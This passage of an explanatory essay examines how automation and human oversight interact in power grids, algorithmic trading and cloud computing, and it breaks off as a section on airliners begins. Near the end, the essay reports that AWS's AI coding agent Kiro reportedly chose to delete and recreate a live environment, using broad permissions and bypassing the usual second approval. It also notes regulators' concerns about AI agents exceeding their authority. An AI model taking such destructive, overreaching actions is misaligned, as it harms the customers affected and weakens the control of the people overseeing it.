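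Bainbridge warned that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and the same limit applies to automatic defences. Before 2025, Europe had never had a major blackout from high voltage, and engineers had mostly studied voltages that were too low. The grid lacked equipment that responded to the voltage itself, and more relays and load shedding of the same kind would not have helped.

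### What the panel recommended and what Spain changed

The expert panel of 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation, to analyse this in detail and consider a common European approach. The panel also wanted generators to respond to the voltage wherever possible and Spain to keep its main network between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do.

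Other recommendations give people more to do. Grid companies should check that relay settings match what the system needs, and should investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong. Operators should be able to see their reserves of reactive power. On 28 April they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports. In effect, the panel's voluntary recommendations would automate more of the individual decisions and have people pay closer attention to the policy decisions.

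Spain had been slow to make one of those policy decisions, a reform of its voltage-control procedures. Red Eléctrica sent the reform to the regulator in July 2021, and in 2022 the regulator chose to test it before approving it. After the blackout, the government urged the regulator to approve it. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026.

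In the meantime, Red Eléctrica relied more on gas-fired power stations to keep the grid stable, which is expensive. The regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84% and cited this use of gas among its reasons, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

People still do most of the work of restarting a grid. After the blackout, this took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed. According to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the CNMC has warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process. The panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, the kind of practice Bainbridge thought operators of automatic plants would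 need.

### The dispute over blame

Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail". In its response to the panel's findings, Red Eléctrica (2026) points to the incorrect disconnections and to conventional power stations that consumed less reactive power than the rules required. It says simulations by panel members from outside the company show that the blackout would not have happened if those stations had consumed more. The panel did find that several large generators met their required level less than 75% of the time. They had little reason to do better, because Spain did not penalise them for falling short.

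The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to a study for their association, AELEC, summarised by Strategic Energy Europe, too few conventional power stations were available in the south, and the operators' actions in the final minutes made the situation worse. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing voltage control that day, fewer than usual. When the operators asked for another, it could not connect before about 15:00. Red Eléctrica replies that its plan met every security criterion and that the panel did not list scheduling among the causes.

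Both sides have a case, because the countermeasures raised the voltage and the generators failed to hold it down. The panel's task was to explain the blackout, and it left liability to the national authorities.

The regulator, the CNMC, opened its proceedings in April 2026. Only three cases allege very serious infringements, against Redeia, which owns Red Eléctrica, the energy company Iberdrola and a third company, ANAT, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The first proposed fines are for minor infringements and are capped at €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The energy company Repsol has sued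 Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million and also holds Red Eléctrica responsible, according to Irigoyen's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (2026).

The parties are arguing about relay thresholds, the scheduling of power stations, the fixed proportion and the half-hour before the collapse, and hardly at all about choices people made after 12:32.

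### The 2003 blackout in North America

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, the operators had plenty of time. At 14:14 the alarm program failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The screens still showed data, and the operators, who didn't know that the program had stopped, took the lack of new alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

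Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators did not realise how weak their system had become. Just before 16:06, a relay disconnected a fourth line, which was overloaded. The relay had responded to the high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. The cascade that followed lasted about seven minutes.

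The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated concluded that FirstEnergy could probably have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. That decision was up to the operators, who had an hour after the first line was lost but didn't know there was anything to decide. They needed a warning that their alarms had failed. The Spanish operators knew their grid was in difficulty and acted on it, but then had 78 seconds, a problem that faster switches would have addressed.

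### Software and AI in grid control

Software increasingly influences how a grid behaves, and most of that software does not use AI. As solar and wind farms replace large rotating generators, the grid's response to a disturbance depends more on the programs in thousands of inverters. Bialek writes that engineers understand a single inverter well, but not how thousands behave together. The first swing on 28 April came from controls of this kind. Around 2010, engineers generally thought that a grid could not take more than 20–25% of its power from wind and sun without serious problems. Ireland's limit is now 80%. The grid's complexity and automation have grown together, and the automation is one source of the complexity.

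An automatic shunt reactor doesn't need AI either, because it only has to compare the voltage with a threshold and close a switch. In control rooms, AI mostly gathers and analyzes information for people, who then decide what to do. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that searches reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by keyword.

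The law doesn't fix that boundary. North American reliability standards require certified operators to staff the control desks, but don't reserve every switching decision for them. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply, and allows it only if people can oversee it. If a system has to act within 78 seconds, people would have to oversee it mainly by setting its limits and testing it beforehand.

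## Stock and futures trading by algorithm

Traders in financial markets set deadlines for one another, whereas on a power grid physics sets them. Suppose a seller is offering a share at $10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth $10.02. A buyer who reacts first can buy the share before the seller raises the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found signs of this in trades on a US futures market in May 2010. When the fastest traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next. A person can't withdraw an offer that quickly, so anyone who wants to leave offers in such a market needs a program to manage them. When one firm automates, other firms have less time to react and must automate too, even if the market has no more parts than before.

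### From one instruction to thousands of orders

People still decide a lot at the start of a trade. *Final Notice* (2024), an enforcement decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the route an order could take through the London systems of the American bank Citigroup.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to sell, and how much | A trader |
| Which selling strategy to use | A trader, from a menu |
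| When to sell, and in what slices | An algorithm |
| Which exchange to send each slice to | A routing program |
| Which buyer gets the shares | The exchange's matching program |

The algorithm splits the trader's instruction for one stock, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. A common strategy aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the day's average with busy periods counting for more. If a fifth of a stock's trading usually happens in the first hour, the algorithm sells about a fifth of the order then. Splitting the order also hides its size from other traders, who would lower their bids if they knew it.

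A parent order is both an individual decision to sell and a policy decision for its child orders. Machines therefore make close to 100% of child-order decisions but a much lower share of parent-order decisions.

Official estimates also vary with what they count. The FCA's notice uses a definition from European law, which covers trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention. High-frequency trading is a narrower category, in which firms use very fast programs and usually trade with their own money. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, estimated its share of trading in a sample of 100 stocks in May 2013.

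| What counts as high-frequency trading | Share of value traded | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| All trading by firms whose main business it is | 24% | 58% |
| Any firm's trading in a stock where it changes or cancels orders very quickly | 43% | 76% |

Fast traders account for a larger share of orders than of trades because they cancel most of their orders. Neither method is designed to capture the algorithms banks use to split investors' large orders into smaller ones, so the full algorithmic share was probably higher. The figures are more than a decade old.

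### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $50,000.

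At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm programmed to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

Fast traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each resale added to the volume, and the algorithm sold faster as volume rose.

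A simplified model shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose other investors trade V₀ contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands m times in all. If the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, total volume settles at

V = V₀ / (1 − 0.09m)

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Total volume | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × V₀ | 0.10 × V₀ |
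| 5 | 1.8 × V₀ | 0.16 × V₀ |
| 10 | 10 × V₀ | 0.90 × V₀ |

If m is above 11, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster and faster until it has finished or nobody is buying. The real m is unknown and would have varied from minute to minute, but the design flaw doesn't depend on it. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large order, but here much of the volume came from the same contracts being bought and sold repeatedly.

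By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number that morning. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, said in Senate testimony that several traders then sold a combined 1,100 contracts and the price fell by more than 1% in about half a second.

That fall triggered an automatic safeguard. Some investors leave stop orders, which are orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange's software paused trading if such a chain of sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did at the start of each trading day.

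Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. Nobody can be sure the fall would have continued without the pause. But the mutual fund's algorithm kept running afterwards and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while prices rose, so its selling was not enough to bring prices down once other buyers had returned.

The pause covered only futures, and the prices of many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny because certain dealers met their duty to offer a price by naming one at which they never expected to trade.

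### What caused the crash

CME Group (2010) objected to the attention on the mutual fund because the fund's sales were less than 5% of the total during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and more than half of its sales came while prices were rising. Both points fit the regulators' timeline. An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes up only 5% of the current minute's if volume has nearly doubled, so the fund's small share may reflect how fast volume was growing more than how little the fund mattered. CME Group also had an interest in the answer. It later said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash (CME Group, 2015), which is hard to reconcile with the regulators' joint report, since that report starts with a sale of futures.

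Fast traders got much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had every account's trades for that day and the three before it, found that fast traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling when prices fell. Over those four days, the fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. They could pass contracts along quickly but could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The regulators' report drew partly on an early version of this work, so the two sources are not independent.

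In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They present suggestive evidence that this activity broke down before the crash, so the mutual fund could sell only to buyers in one market. At the worst moment, E-minis were on offer for more than 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge article, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, puts the extra cost to the mutual fund at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make it a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause.

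In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the crash. They are unlikely to have caused it, since the nervous market and the mutual fund's sale explain the data well without them.

None of these explanations requires a program to have malfunctioned. As with the relays in Spain, each owner had set up a program for its own purposes, and nobody had tested what the programs would do together.

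### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's routing program received parent orders and sent child orders. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

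In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off marker, that had once activated the old code. A technician then installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the routing program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled.

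Over 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff noticed a problem almost at once, because a large position was building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the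 team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading then, but a person could not have, even with a better screen. People had their best chance to prevent the losses earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation or proper monitoring of the emails could have prevented the whole event.

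Knight had also had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index, instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the instruction came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

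A field on the screen should have exposed the error by showing the total value. But a data feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 instead of the real one. The field therefore read −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting to sell $58 million worth.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates large British banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A last box showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Because a person approved the order twice, it clearly counts as human in the loop. Experiments on supervisors have since given reasons why people click through such lists.

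Automatic limits did better, as the FCA's figures show.

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Machines stopped about 94% of the order by value. The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion had gone through when the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. That was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

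The monitoring teams did not catch the error. The usual desk had handed over to another because of staff leave, and the covering desk did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. When the market dropped, its staff rang other desks and searched the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. The trader found the error alone, after noticing that the trading desk's overall position looked wrong.

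Two policy decisions mattered more than any of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. A block like New York's would have cancelled the whole basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years. During the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the basket limit in London and restored the 5% threshold. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total, and the Prudential Regulation Authority said it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls before the error.

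### Limits, kill switches and halts

Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule has required American brokers to have controls that stop mistaken orders, and orders beyond a preset financial limit, from reaching an exchange. The rule was in force when Knight's software failed, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under it, over a trading incident that "disrupted the markets" (SEC, 2013). The rule lets software decide on individual orders but holds a named person responsible for the policy, by requiring the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 that mentioned only "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this differed from certifying the controls themselves.

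A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. It helps only if someone decides to use it, and staff who aren't sure what is wrong have a reason to wait, because stopping in the middle of a trade can leave the firm holding half of a position it meant to balance. Knight's staff could have disconnected from the market at any time in those 45 minutes. A rule written beforehand, such as to disconnect first if nobody can explain a position, would have spared them from weighing the risks of stopping while the program traded.

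Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. US regulators replaced their first emergency measures with price bands, which took effect in 2013. For most large companies' shares, trades can normally take place only within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under a separate rule, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, with further halts at 13% and 20%. The market reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

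These halts happen automatically, without anyone approving them in the moment, but they are meant to give people time. A 15-minute halt lets a fund manager read the news, talk to colleagues and change an order, while a five-second halt lets someone who is already watching cancel one. CME Group credits the five-second pause in 2010 with letting traders enter the orders that led to the recovery, though many of those orders must have come from programs. Even if few people had time to think, the pause helped by breaking a chain of sales in which each triggered the next.

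A halt in one market can cause trouble in another. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so they were less willing to buy it. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a newer safeguard against sudden moves that ties related markets together more closely. When a futures contract is paused, the options based on it are paused too, and they stay paused for a few seconds after the futures resume.

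### Regulators on AI in trading

The programs in all three cases followed fixed rules that people had written. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might change if trading programs learn their own strategies. One concern was that many firms would rely on similar models and so buy and sell at the same time. Another was that a model might learn that market stress increases its profits and act to make stress more likely, without anyone intending it to.

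The first concern is familiar, since traders with similar strategies have long sold at the same time. The second is newer and harder to test for. An engineer who read the mutual fund's selling rule in 2010 could have seen that it ignored the price. A learned strategy may have no explicit rule to read, and it may cause harm only under conditions that the tests left out.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discusses AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it lists include agents that act without a person's approval, agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and chains of steps that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Limits on order size and on a firm's total position don't depend on how a program reached its decision, so they work on a learned strategy as well as on fixed-rule code like Knight Capital's Power Peg. They are less effective when many firms' programs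 sell together while each stays within its limits. The main defence against that is still to halt the market.

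## Cloud computing and the Amazon outage of October 2025

An exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes, but customers expect a cloud service to run all the time. Cloud companies rent computers, storage and databases over the internet to other businesses, which run their websites and apps on them. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in the automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. It disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among other services, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which mainly covers a later incident.

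### Hundreds of thousands of records

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name, such as a website's, into the numerical address of a machine. If it returns no address, other computers can't connect, even if every machine behind the name is working.

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Load balancers distribute requests across its servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a service like DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, the company's term for a cluster of data centres in one part of the world. Software updates these records as AWS adds servers, hardware fails and traffic shifts.

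If a region has 200,000 records and each needs one change a week that takes a person a minute, the work would take about 3,300 hours a week, or 83 full-time staff, for one service in one region. AWS has 39 regions and hundreds of services. The real workload would be much larger, because the software builds a complete new set of records for every update. The work grows with the number of servers, rather than the number of pairs as it might with satellites, but there are still too many servers for people to do it by hand.

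Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the system in a December 2025 talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each load balancer has a weight. When a program looks up DynamoDB's address, DNS picks a load balancer at random, and one with twice the weight comes up twice as often. Setting a weight is therefore a small policy decision, which software makes. Automation now also issues most of the instructions to add capacity or move traffic, whereas a trader at Citigroup still gave the parent order.

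### How an old plan emptied the record

A program called the Planner checks the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and their weights. Another program, the Enactor, applies the plan by changing the DNS records. DynamoDB has several names, including one for a newer type of internet address, and the Enactor updates them one at a time.

Each region has three Enactors that do the same job in separate groups of data centres, so the work continues if one fails. An Enactor has to obtain a lock on a name before changing its records. If another Enactor holds the lock, the first one waits and tries again.

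An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. If it then has to wait, another Enactor may apply a newer plan, and the delayed Enactor can overwrite that plan with its older one. The designers had accepted this risk because the old plan would normally be only slightly out of date, and an Enactor would soon replace it.

On 19 October, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row. The Planner was also producing plans much faster than before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The delayed Enactor's plan became far older than the designers had considered. The table shows what happened next, with plan numbers Howard made up for illustration.

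| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the one in use, then waits for a lock | Applies newer plans |
| 2 | Still waiting | Finishes applying plan 145 and starts to clean up very old plans |
| 3 | Gets the lock and replaces plan 145 with plan 110 on DynamoDB's main name | Still cleaning up |
| 4 | Continues with its old plan | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old |

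Deleting plan 110 removed every address from the DNS record for DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, lookups of that name returned no addresses, so programs that used it could not open new connections.

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because it appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Howard said most new plans came from adding capacity or moving traffic in bulk, neither of which was urgent. The automation was therefore making many decisions more often than necessary, and he said the fault would never have surfaced if the system had generated fewer plans.

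### Why the automation could not repair itself

The empty record should have lasted only until an Enactor applied the next plan, but a rollback feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor switched a name to a new plan, it also saved a rollback record pointing to the previous plan so that engineers could return to it quickly. The two changes had to go through together or not at all. Since the previous plan no longer existed, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the whole update failed.

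Having three Enactors protected against the failure of one machine, but it didn't help here because all three ran the same code and depended on the same missing plan.

The software blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five features that together caused the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. All five were meant to make the system more reliable, and the blog describes each as a good design decision. These safeguards interfered with one another even though Amazon designed and ran the whole system itself, whereas the relays and power plants that brought down the grid in Spain had many owners with different interests.

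Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault. Howard said engineers might run a test a million times without seeing the sequence of events that triggered it. AWS uses formal models for some other parts of DynamoDB. These are mathematical descriptions that let a computer check every state a system can reach. AWS had no such model of the DNS automation. When engineers built one after the outage, they found that the original design was sound and that later changes to the code had introduced the race. A model of the original design would therefore have missed the fault unless someone had updated it as the code changed.

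### Recovery by hand

AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the trouble to DynamoDB's DNS records. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms. One identified the cause, but the team needed 15 minutes to sort through the rest. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had been misled by a lack of alarms, whereas these engineers had too many, partly because adding another alarm had been a common response to earlier incidents. The plans also had long random identifiers, which are easy for machines but hard for tired people to tell apart.

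Many of the repair tools depended on the Enactor, which had failed. The engineers first got some internal tools working again, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored the records. Some customers had to wait until 2:40, because DNS servers keep copies of recent answers, including empty ones.

DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours. The rest of the outage came from systems that relied on it, particularly EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, but as leases expired, EC2 could no longer start new ones on the affected servers.

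When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases and made no progress. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the program can renew r leases a minute, splits this capacity equally among the N waiting leases, and abandons any attempt that takes longer than T minutes. Each renewal takes N/r minutes, so they all succeed if N is below rT and all fail if it is above. At 1,000 renewals a minute with a five-minute limit, a queue of 4,900 clears in just under five minutes, but a queue of 5,100 never clears because every attempt fails and goes back into the queue.

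AWS said it had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Its engineers worked carefully to avoid making it worse, and several remedies failed. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied the machines' queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. The engineers lacked a procedure, readable identifiers and tools that didn't rely on the broken part, but AWS's account doesn't suggest that a loss of skill was the problem.

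Automatic failover, which moves traffic away from equipment that seems broken, caused the next problem. EC2 was starting new virtual computers before their network connections were ready. Health checks on AWS's Network Load Balancer failed for these computers and then succeeded moments later, so the software repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. The extra checking overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered failovers that removed capacity from whole groups of data centres, leaving some customers' applications without enough.

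AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Like load shedding in Spain, failover would have been a sensible response to a different fault. It works when a few machines have broken and the others can take their traffic, but here the health checks were failing on machines that worked.

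### Switching the automation off and on again

AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, because the same race condition could have occurred in any region. Howard said AWS had finished doing this by 5:38 a.m. Pacific time. Stopping them was safe because existing DNS records keep working if nobody changes them. The company might not have been able to add capacity in the meantime, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead and could wait. AWS therefore seems to have left many of these decisions unmade for a while instead of handing them to people.

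Engineers had fixed the race condition by 22 October, installed the fix in one region by 24 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. AWS promised additional protections against applying an incorrect plan. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test the recovery of server leases, and slow incoming work when a queue gets long. These measures limit the automation more tightly, but machines still make the individual decisions.

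Howard said a larger change was already under way to divide DynamoDB into cells, each with its own DNS management. A similar mistake would then affect one cell instead of a whole region. His team has also considered separate routes for urgent and routine updates, so that routine ones could go through slowly and carefully. But an emergency route that engineers rarely use might fail when they need it, so Bainbridge's argument for regular practice applies to software too.

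### AI agents that diagnose faults

Cloud companies now sell AI agents to do the kind of diagnosis that took Amazon's engineers 50 minutes. When an alarm goes off, AWS DevOps Agent searches logs, code and recent changes for the cause and proposes a fix. AWS reports that when nine teams at Amazon Ads used it on live systems in April and May 2026, it produced an analysis for an average of 86% of tickets, and the average time to resolve a problem fell by 33%. The 86% figure doesn't measure how many of the analyses were right.

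Howard gave a more detailed example from the investigation after the outage, when his team gave Amazon Q, an AI assistant, the logs from three systems and asked for the sequence of events. Q picked out a failure from about a minute after the outage began, which was an effect of the fault rather than its cause. This still narrowed the search, and the engineers worked out the rest. Q later compared the formal model with the code and found the differences that had led to the race condition, along with others that were deliberate simplifications in the model.

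An agent that only diagnoses faults makes no automated decisions in the sense used here, since a person still chooses the fix. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give its agent read-only access to their systems. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, created in June 2026, lets the agent make "operator-approved" changes. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* explains that a person must approve each change before the agent receives temporary permission for that operation alone. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

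Microsoft has gone further with its Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. According to Microsoft, in October 2025 the agent by default made no changes without a person's explicit approval, but customers can also choose fully automated responses. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) says the company itself has used the agent on more than 3,000 services and 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention.

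That is close to a published figure for the automated share, and such figures are rare. But "up to" may describe only the best results, and Microsoft is advertising a product. The figure also counts every incident equally, so an outage like Amazon's would count no more than a minor fault. If the agent mostly resolves familiar faults, people are left with the unusual ones.

### The Kiro interruption

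In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a live system, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". It had the same permissions as the engineer using it and could make the change without the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

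Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. It added that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

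The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. Amazon blames the policy decision to grant broad permissions, while the newspaper's sources emphasise the agent's individual decision to delete the system. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it, and an engineer with the same permissions might have tried something less drastic. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Afterwards, AWS required a second person's review for access to live systems, which gave people more control over these changes.

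Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon says only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer incorrect advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer decided to follow the advice, so the decision wouldn't count as automated. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which a senior manager planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

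In December 2026 AWS announced a preview of AWS Greenlight, a service that could reduce the need for such approvals. A company writes rules for its agents, and the software uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). People would then choose the rules instead of approving each important action. A rule against deleting live systems could have stopped Kiro, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand.

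## Airliners: when pilot and machine disagree

AWS could switch off its faulty automation worldwide because the existing DNS records kept working without it. An airliner in flight has no such safe default. If the autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, somebody has to start flying the aircraft immediately. If the pilot's and the machine's steering commands conflict, one has to override the other.

### From five people to two

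Many long-haul airliners of the late 1940s had five people in the cockpit. Equipment replaced three of them over about 40 years.

| Job | Work | What replaced it | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sent and received messages, often in Morse code | Clearer voice radio, which pilots could use themselves | 1950s and 1960s |
| Navigator | Worked out the position from stars and radio beacons | Navigation computers | 1960s and 1970s |
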